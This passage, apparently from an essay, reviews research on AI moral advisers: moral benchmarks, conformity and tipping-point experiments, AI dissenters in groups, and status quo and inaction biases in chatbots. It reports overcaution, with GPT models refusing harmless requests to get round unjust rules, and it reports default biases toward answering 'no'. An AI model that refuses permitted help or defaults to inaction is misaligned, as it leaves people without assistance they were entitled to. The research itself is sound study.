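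Another test builds on *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote detailed marking schemes. In one dilemma, an AI at a chess academy must decide whether to give fewer suggestions to students who have come to rely on it. The best models scored about 60 to 70 per cent, but this was hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Lazar and a colleague therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, using the instructions the philosophers had received. By the benchmark's own scoring, these schemes matched the experts' by up to 89 per cent. The two researchers also found that some of the experts' criteria were ambiguous, and that removing the ambiguities significantly raised the models' original scores.

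The models did less well at holding consistent values. Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the last (saving ten lives ranks above saving one, for example). Models then chose between these statements and unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model that hadn't yet had preference training scored 10 per cent. Models seemed less coherent on statements unlike those in their training. If that holds up, it is a problem for moral exploration, because views that hardly anyone has proposed are also rare in training data.

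A more basic difficulty is how to score a dissenting answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. Three-quarters of them compared the models' judgements with a reference, such as the opinions of experts or a crowd. A model that condemned slavery would have lost marks on such a test in 1730s Philadelphia. Lazar avoids assuming a single right answer, and asks whether a response is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, though the Quakers who disowned Benjamin Lay evidently thought he was outside that range. These results are good evidence that models can reason within accepted morality, but much weaker evidence that they would notice where it is wrong.

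Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. A good adviser in Philadelphia would have had to recognise that it had almost no information about what enslaved people thought.

### Queloz on the limits of AI advisers

The Swiss philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks the nature of ethics itself limits AI moral advisers. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from the idea that truths in many fields form a consistent, connected whole. A model that has learned most of the geography of Europe can fill gaps and catch errors because the facts have to fit together. Moral truths fit together less neatly. A doctor may have good reason both to tell a dying patient everything and to spare him, and no general truth settles how much each reason counts. This makes it harder than in geography for a model to work out new truths from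 those it has learned, so people have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by tailoring the adviser to the person. Lang argues that an adviser with a fixed creed would answer every doubt by defending that creed, and might stifle a user whose views were changing. He prefers a personalised adviser that reasons with its user and confronts her with gaps between her values and her conduct. Muriel Leuenberger instead favours a general adviser that shows everyone competing views. Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that the untidiness of ethics limits both kinds.

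Queloz also has a political objection to Lang's proposal. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), he warns that personalised advisers may turn structural injustices into projects of self-improvement. For example, an adviser might help a nurse become more patient with an unfair rota. This objection is close to Elizabeth Anderson's concern with collective action, and better moral reasoning by the AI wouldn't remove the problem.

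The argument about systematic truth is less damaging to moral reform than it looks, because many reformers took a principle that people already accepted and applied it to someone they had left out. Mary Wollstonecraft, for example, argued that the rights of men belonged to women too. Language models seem well suited to finding such inconsistencies. But pointing one out may only start an argument, as with slaveholders who accepted the Golden Rule but disputed what it required of them.

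### One adviser for everyone

Even if one AI became a better moral judge than almost anybody, it might be a mistake for everyone to consult it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the same worry about decisions such as hiring. In an algorithmic monoculture, all employers rank job applicants with the same program, while in a polyculture they use different ones. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, but they take seriously one objection, that it may discourage exploration.

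Hedden and Raghavan model exploration as a choice between two options with unknown rates of success. People arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever option has done better so far. In the monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few that everyone sees at the start. They prove that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better.

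Suppose that towns can either imprison children who steal or supervise them at home, and that supervision works better. By bad luck, the first few supervised children steal again. If every town follows one adviser, they may all give up supervision and so gather no further evidence in its favour. Suppose instead that the towns form five groups with separate advisers, and that each group has a one-in-five chance of giving up supervision too early. If the groups' luck is independent, all five will do so only about three times in 10,000.

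Variety has this advantage only if the shared program is no better than each of the separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated an "ensemble", a single shared program that pools all the information the separate programs start with. In a hiring simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, employers using the ensemble chose much better candidates than employers using separate programs. At the end, the ensemble's results identified the best candidates about as well as the separate programs' results did. A large language model, which is trained on text by millions of writers, might look like an ensemble of moral opinion.

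The defence carries over to moral views only in part. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms that share a ranking have to try candidates further down the list. People don't have to try different moral views, since everyone can hold the same one at once. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some fields lack this protection, such as film awards, which could all go to one actor. They expect competition to help there, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. Firms can similarly profit by finding good candidates whom their rivals have overlooked. But a person who finds something that others have overlooked morally may not benefit from it, as when Lay's neighbours disowned him.

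Pooling is also less useful in ethics. It works best when errors are independent, and the people of a slave society shared many of their errors. A variety of advisers wouldn't have helped much either if they had all learned from the same people. An ensemble also needs separate judgements to pool. Hedden and Raghavan point out that an employer might have to ask every hiring manager's opinion to build one, which could defeat the purpose of having a program. A moral ensemble would likewise depend on people continuing to form their own views.

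Proponents' best argument for a shared adviser comes from related models in which a small share of people who ignore the recommendations, or who like taking risks, explores enough for everyone. This suggests that a society could rely heavily on one AI and still learn from the few who explore. But their results have to reach the AI and change its advice, which wouldn't happen if it always stated the majority view.

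Trying a moral view also often yields no visible result, unlike trying one of the options in the model. The towns can count how many children steal again, but no such count would have shown a planter that slavery was wrong. The case for variety is therefore clearest for what Mill called experiments of living, where people can see how a new practice turns out.

### A tool for practising disagreement

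Developers could also use AI to supply the opponent that Wark thinks good reasoning needs. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, built a prototype called CONSIDER for topics such as abortion, immigration and war. They based it on Mill's reasons for listening to opponents. A session has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
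2. An AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct or confirm.
3. A separate AI writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's values and the commitments he won't give up.
4. Another AI argues from this profile. It also asks questions and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Other AIs analyse the conversation, showing her where the sides agreed and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

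The researchers fix the opponent's profile before the argument begins so that sycophancy doesn't gradually shift his views towards the user's. They also don't want to move people towards the middle. If someone's opinion on immigration shifts from 7 to 4 on a scale, she may have reconsidered it, or she may just be tired or deferring to the AI.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps anyone understand a disagreement better. Their findings so far come from sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with the AI to arguing with people, adopt its summary of their values as their own, try to win, or become more entrenched. The opposing profiles might come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. The researchers present the tool as preparation for conversations with other people.

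Two features of the design could limit its value for moral exploration. First, the list contains issues that already divide people, but a society's worst mistakes may be practices that hardly anyone questions. A similar list in Philadelphia in 1700 might well have left out slavery. Second, the last stage assesses the user's humility. Lay would surely have scored badly, and a low score could lead a user to doubt a sound but unpopular conviction.

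### Help for isolated dissenters

Jeremy Bentham wrote his defence of sex between men with no movement to support him, and he didn't publish it. He could have shown it to a chatbot without ruining his reputation. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research in which people feared judgement less when talking to chatbots than when talking to other people. Lay was lucky to find Thomas Tryon's books and befriend Ralph Sandiford. Someone today who is uneasy about a common practice could use a chatbot to find the best arguments on her side in a few minutes, along with the strongest replies and the names of groups that agree with her. If she knows nobody who shares her unease, this could decide whether she pursues it.

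One objection is that Bentham already had good arguments, and his main obstacle was fear of publishing them, which a private listener can't remove. A chatbot might have helped him improve the essay for years while it remained unpublished. More independent reasoning leads to more dissent only if people share their views with other people.

Dissenters may need practical help as well as arguments. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an Ohio farmer who asked how to hide someone escaping from slavery would have been asking for help in breaking federal law. Lazar and two colleagues tested how AI models respond to people who want to get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok seldom refused, even when a request was plainly harmful. Claude and Google's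 Gemini distinguished between the cases better, but all the models sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it. Lazar attributes this to the models' training rather than a lack of ability, so developers could probably reduce it.

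## How few dissenters can change a group, and whether they must be sincere

If reliance on AI makes moral dissent rarer, the harm depends on how many dissenters a reform needs. A society that needs only a handful could lose most of its critics and still change, while one that needs a quarter of its members to dissent might stall after a small loss. Psychologists and economists have studied this in small groups since the 1950s, often by instructing some members to disagree with the rest. More recently, researchers have used AI systems as the dissenters. If those systems can have the same effect as human dissenters, premise 4 of the argument, that nothing else makes up for the loss, is doubtful.

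### The effect of a single ally

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds those students all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter never did.

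When Asch gave students an ally who answered correctly, they made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the ally was wrong and chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice. The majority's power came mostly from its unanimity. Its size mattered little beyond three people, since students erred 31.8 per cent of the time against three opponents and 31.2 per cent of the time against fifteen.

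The students didn't stay independent once they lost their ally. In one experiment the ally answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. When he then joined the majority, the students began to give in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Their errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

These students could see the right answer, so they resemble people who already suspect a practice is wrong but keep quiet, as Christopher Brown thinks most eighteenth-century Britons did about slavery. Asch's results are weaker evidence about people who have no such doubts.

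For people who have doubts, each extra dissenter matters less when there are already many, so a community with many critics can lose half of them and still leave almost every doubter with an ally. Suppose nine people are discussing a practice that one of them privately doubts, and each of the other eight independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting aloud. The doubter then has a 57 per cent chance of hearing at least one ally. If AI advice halved everyone's chance of objecting, her chance of hearing an ally would fall to 34 per cent. But if each of the others had started with a 50 per cent chance of objecting, halving it would only reduce her chance from over 99 per cent to 90 per cent.

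### Consistency

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could persuade people of something they didn't see for themselves. In groups of six, two members working for the experimenters called blue slides green. According to the summary *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, when the two called all 36 slides green, the other four members answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, compared with 1.25 per cent when the two said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times.

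An average of about three slides per person is a modest effect for a minority that made up a third of the group. But the consistent minority also changed how people sorted colours in a separate test. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) describe this as an influence on both private and public responses. If moral dissent works similarly, counting only the people who openly change sides will underestimate its effect.

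The slides really were blue, so a consistent minority can also persuade people of a mistake.

The result also suggests that AI advice could weaken dissent without reducing the number of dissenters. Tennant, Henke and colleagues found that reordering the considerations often changed a model's moral verdict. A dissenter who consulted a chatbot each time her doubts returned might get different answers and begin to waver in public, which would reduce her influence.

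### A committed minority of a quarter

Asch and Moscovici counted individual answers. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a whole group's established practice. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30.

1. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face.
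2. Both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.
3. Every group soon settled on a single name.
4. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, whatever it cost them.

In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of members, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it, and at 31 per cent everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

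This happens because people choose the name that has recently worked best. A few dissenters cause some failed matches, but someone who keeps meeting them eventually does better by switching to their name. Each person who switches gives the next more reason to do the same.

Suppose a reform in a society of 100 people needs a committed minority of 25 per cent to succeed. With 27 committed dissenters, the reform succeeds and most of the others follow. If AI advice leads five of the dissenters to drop the matter, the remaining 22 win over a few people but the old practice survives. The same loss would hardly matter to a minority of 45, which would still succeed with 40, or to a minority of 12, which would have failed even without losing five.

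Most movements grow over time, so a loss of dissent could also delay a reform. Suppose that a committed minority starts at 5 per cent of the population, grows by one percentage point a year, and reaches the 25 per cent needed for reform after 20 years. If reliance on AI removes a fifth of the dissenters at every stage, reaching 25 per cent takes a little over 26 years. But if the movement would have peaked at 30 per cent, the same loss limits it to 24 per cent, and the reform never happens. With these figures, the loss stops only movements that would otherwise have peaked between 25 and about 31 per cent, and delays those that would have grown larger.

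Nobody knows the threshold for a real moral reform. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 per cent to be universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Their participants had no reason to care which name they used, whereas a planter who gave up slavery would lose his fortune. Moral conviction might raise the threshold by making the majority more stubborn, or make it easier to reach by producing dissenters who won't give up. The participants also had equal power, while a few members of Parliament could do more to end the slave trade than thousands of people who couldn't vote.

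The experiment is also about behaviour rather than belief. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* says that a committed minority can change what people regard as acceptable, and that behaviours such as online bullying and public racism might spread this way.

### When people want change but won't go first

The experiment by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, more closely resembled a society with a bad norm. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, the students began to earn more from green, until they would all have been better off if everyone had switched.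 But when the two students in a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was largest for those whose choice was rarest.

Nobody in these societies was working for the experimenters, so change depended on someone choosing to go first. Andreoni and colleagues predicted what would happen using a tipping threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(b/p), where b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty. The threshold is the share of people who must already have switched before switching is worthwhile even for someone who thinks her own choice won't hasten the change.

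Someone who thinks her choice will bring the change forward by γ rounds has a lower personal threshold, 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p). She is willing to go first when that threshold falls to zero. To go first, she has to believe she will bring the change forward by a round and a half if the tipping threshold is 30 per cent, or by about six rounds if it is 43 per cent.

The researchers ran six societies under each of nine conditions.

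| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leaders of change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
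| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline societies, a norm survived even though hardly anyone still wanted it. Letting people set the penalties barely helped. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, explains that people who preferred the old norm chose high penalties at first, and that later, people who wanted change also chose them to avoid the costs of a transition.

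The poll worked nearly as well as lowering the threshold, although it added no dissenters and didn't change the penalties. A society might therefore need fewer dissenters if its members could easily learn what others privately think. Private conversations with chatbots could make this harder, because someone who confides her doubts to a chatbot hasn't told her neighbours. But a poll helps only if many people already want change. In Philadelphia in 1700, when most leading Quakers owned slaves, a poll would probably have strengthened the existing norm.

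People who tolerated risk and disliked conformity were the most likely to go first. Most of those who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies that changed. This somewhat supports the idea that an easy answer wouldn't have tempted someone like Benjamin Lay. AI advice may discourage the people who would join next more than the first dissenters, and Andreoni and colleagues found that a society needs both groups in order to change. Rewarding leaders produced a group of early dissenters in every society, but only half of those societies changed.

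### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill thought people should hear an unpopular opinion from someone who believes it. The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the group. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains her account of the first experiment. Participants in groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups the remaining member argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were word for word the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

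Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In a further experiment, they told some participants what the advocate really thought and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent worked better than devil's advocacy, even when the advocate agreed with his assigned position. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is playing a role.

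Assigned dissent can sometimes help. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. A devil's advocate made groups less likely to keep backing a losing choice, but only if their members had initially disagreed. Assigned dissent may help a group use the disagreement it already has, but it may do little if AI advice has made the members think alike.

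Nemeth's "sincere" dissenter was also fictional, since the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Asch, Moscovici and Centola used confederates too, so a dissenter can influence people without being sincere. But to stimulate thought, he seems to need the others to believe he means it, which is a problem for an AI that everyone knows has been told to disagree.

### AI in the dissenter's role

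An AI devil's advocate has no standing in the group to lose. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which such an advocate led groups to examine information more carefully and, under certain conditions, improved their predictions of risk.

Dissent may have less effect where some members have power over others. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to make decisions such as whom to promote. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. In half of the groups, an AI raised objections after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior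 could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own.

The AI's own objections made juniors more satisfied with the discussion. One said she no longer felt like the only one who stood out, and Asch's students may have felt the same when they had an ally. But the final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also found greater satisfaction but no significant gain in how safe people felt disagreeing. Several of the juniors' scores are identical in the two papers, so they probably share data and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

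Juniors felt less safe disagreeing when the AI passed on their views, rating their safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 when there was no AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior told the researchers. The junior's dissent was real, but it lost force because it seemed to come from a machine. The study had only twelve juniors in each half, and they were defending preferences the researchers had assigned them. Even so, the result fits Nemeth's, and it suggests that people who let an AI speak for them may have less influence than they would in person.

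AI systems seem better at breaking up a consensus among other AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, and then reconsider after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. When all three AIs disagreed with a person's income prediction, the person switched to their answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for switching to the majority's answer when one of the three dissented.

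This independence also led people to reject good advice. When one AI dissented, people kept a correct answer against a mistaken majority 60 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent when the AIs were unanimous. But they accepted a correct majority's advice only 46 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent. The split cases may have been harder than the unanimous ones, which could explain part of the difference. When five AIs divided three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy.

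These were questions of fact, and people may treat moral questions differently. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual and value-based questions with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions most when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two took their side. On value questions, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Some participants dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and thought the lone opponent was more independent. An AI dissenter may therefore be more persuasive when its disagreement doesn't look staged.

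Centola's confederates made the old convention costly for everyone who met them, which none of these advisers could do. A chatbot that criticises slave-grown sugar doesn't buy sugar, so a planter loses no sales when it objects. But AI agents can also take part in a group themselves. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that the agents' influence depended on their agreeing with each other at the start and sticking to what they said, as Moscovici's minority did. People were generally less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. In groups with the highest share of agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although people there were the least satisfied with the result.

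Software could therefore supply a committed minority, but the size of that minority would depend on whoever paid for the software, not on how many people had come to think a practice was wrong. Centola and colleagues raise a similar worry about governments that pay people to steer discussions on social media.

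## Whether AI advice favours established moral views

Hardly anyone instructs a chatbot to dissent, so people who ask one for moral advice usually get its default answers. Premise 3 is more worrying if those answers tend to support established views.

A view can be established because most people hold it, or because existing laws and customs embody it. In Philadelphia in the 1730s, majority opinion agreed with law and custom, but the two can differ. In some of the experimental societies of Andreoni and colleagues, a norm survived after hardly anyone still wanted it. A chatbot can also favour the values its developer chose, which may match neither majority opinion nor existing laws and customs.

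### Existing arrangements

Status quo bias means favouring an arrangement because it already exists, when one would reject the same trade-off if it were new. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested language models for this bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas. A political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

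The researchers made 24 scenarios of this kind by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with trade-offs of every size from 1 to 100 per cent, once for a new plan and once for an existing one, for a total of 4,800 questions. Six chatbots answered all of them, giving 28,800 responses. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Only 6.2 per cent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

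DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the existing plan. That figure is a ratio of odds. On average, the chatbots endorsed a plan 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it did not, so they were about twice as likely to endorse an existing plan. Those averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. Doubling is still a large effect when only the starting point changed.

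Wynes and colleagues also asked about recipes and home heating, but found no strong sign of the bias there. With cars, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric model to someone whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. According to University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were already buying them.

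Preferring an existing policy can be reasonable, because the policy may have survived some scrutiny and repealing it can take money or effort. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes tests that removed both reasons by telling models that chance had decided which option counted as the existing one and that switching was free. Several of the effects were then small, though this doesn't prove there was no bias. Some of what Wynes and colleagues measured could therefore be a sensible presumption that policies exist for a reason. Such a presumption may work well for most policies but be disastrous for a practice like slavery, which had survived centuries of scrutiny by people who didn't suffer from it.

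Status quo bias also protects reforms once they have happened. An adviser with this bias would have told Parliament not to abolish the slave trade in 1806, and not to revive it in 1808. In a society that is bad at telling good new moral ideas from bad ones, such an adviser might do more good than harm. Wynes thinks the bias could be useful for things like proven medical advice. He suggests that users who want to offset it ask the chatbot to argue for doing something new.

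### Inaction

A chatbot might also defend existing arrangements because its advice favours inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work, set the greater good against a moral rule. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than the people's did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

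In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" with either wording, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

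A tendency to answer "no" could explain some of the status quo bias that Wynes and colleagues found. In the turbine example, a chatbot that simply tended to say "no" would have rejected both the pause and its repeal. How much of the bias this explains depends on how the researchers worded their other questions.

Inaction usually favours whatever is already happening. A clerk who says nothing about a fraud lets it continue, and a planter who does nothing keeps his slaves. But acting on an established view sometimes means doing something new. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and an adviser biased towards inaction might have told an Ohio farmer not to take part.

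The Philadelphia adviser's conservatism came from its training text, but Cheung and colleagues' fourth study suggests that the biases they found have another source. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one that its developer had trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Maier told Dolan that these biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it is evidence against the idea that chatbots are cautious about moral change simply because most writing is cautious about it.

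All these models are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Huang separately varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and how the answers were labelled. The strength of each effect could range from 0 to 1.

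Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no", and a further 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no pull towards "yes" or "no". But when Huang used neutral labels such as A and B, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls at its highest reasoning setting.

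If the shopkeeper asked these models "Should I free him?", some would lean towards "no" and others towards "yes" for reasons unrelated to slavery. Letting a model state its decision in its own words works better. Huang found that decisions given this way typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions. Huang didn't measure the preference for inaction, so it may or may not persist in newer models.

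### What most people think

If chatbots favour majority views, they should do so most clearly when the majority is overwhelming. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) tested how they respond to a strong local consensus, using 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for relationship advice and readers vote on the replies. He gave each post to four small, inexpensive models and compared their advice with the most popular human reply, scoring each response by how far its wording favoured leaving the relationship over staying.

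| Adviser | Score on all posts | Score on posts where most commenters favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular human reply | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The right-hand column covers 153 posts, mostly about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, on which at least 70 per cent of the eligible comments used the language of leaving. Van Nuenen emphasises that the gap between people and models is widest on these posts. This is partly a result of his method, because he selected them by how often people said "leave". Relative to the human score, three of the four models came slightly closer to the forum on these posts than on the rest. The models do respond to how bad a situation is, but they are much more cautious than people to begin with.

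The models usually identified the same problems as the commenters. All four classified the situation as harmful in 891 posts, but their average score on those posts was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the human replies. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery store. The commenter with the most popular reply told her that she didn't need his permission to live her life and should start planning how to leave. GPT-4.1-nano replied that her frustration was understandable and suggested a conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

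Here the models sided with an existing arrangement, the relationship, against most of the people discussing it. But the forum isn't typical of society. Van Nuenen points out that its voting system rewards bluntness and advice to leave, and that friends or relatives would probably be less extreme, so the models may have been closer to ordinary opinion. Leaving a husband is also harder than recommending it, and the commenters often assumed that the person asking had money and somewhere to go.

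Broader surveys of moral opinion also find differences between models and the public. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes for a study published in 2015. The scenes are based on moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns. In a scene about authority, for example, a girl disobeys her father by taking the car after her curfew. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

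On average, the models rated offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the public's. Defences of slavery relied heavily on the authority of Scripture and of masters, so a model that gives authority less weight might rate them as less persuasive.

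Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they depend on one survey and a fairly small number of questions. Some of the gap could also be due to changes in American opinion since 2015. Despite the gap, models and people ranked the kinds of offence in roughly the same order. A model can also disagree with the average American without holding a new moral view. Putting care and fairness above loyalty and authority is typical of American liberals, so tens of millions of people already hold something like the models' view.

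The gap between models and the public doesn't grow with capability on every test. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, the larger models were fairly close to human judgements, and updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer. But tests of this kind are fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Kirgis avoided the labelling problem by asking for ratings of single scenes, and Huang found ratings much steadier than yes-or-no answers.

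The other nine dilemmas in Cheung and colleagues' first study set self-interest against the common good, for example whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the human participants. Their advice still agreed with established moral views, because most people already approve of saving water in a drought, even if they don't do it.

Such advice could still help moral reform. If Christopher Brown is right that most eighteenth-century Britons already sensed slavery was wrong, an adviser that urged each of them to give up slave-grown sugar might have done more for abolition than an original argument, even though it would have been repeating a view they half accepted. To give that advice, however, the adviser would have had to overcome its own preference for inaction.

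A model's stated opinions can differ from the advice it gives. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compared 31 models' answers to questions about the environment with German survey data and found that the models often expressed progressive views. But Wynes and colleagues found that chatbots hesitate to recommend new policies, and *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, a researcher's article in UBC Magazine, reports that four earlier chatbots favoured cautious, incremental solutions to environmental problems. Someone who judged a chatbot by its stated opinions could therefore expect bolder advice than it gives.

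### What the developer trained the model to do

There is clearer evidence that developers influence AI advice than that the advice favours majority opinion. Llama's biases towards "no" and inaction appeared when it was trained as a chatbot. In Kirgis's survey, models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to public opinion than most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kirgis suspects that the companies' training methods explain this, but his data aren't enough to separate their effect from that of differences in the text the models learned from.

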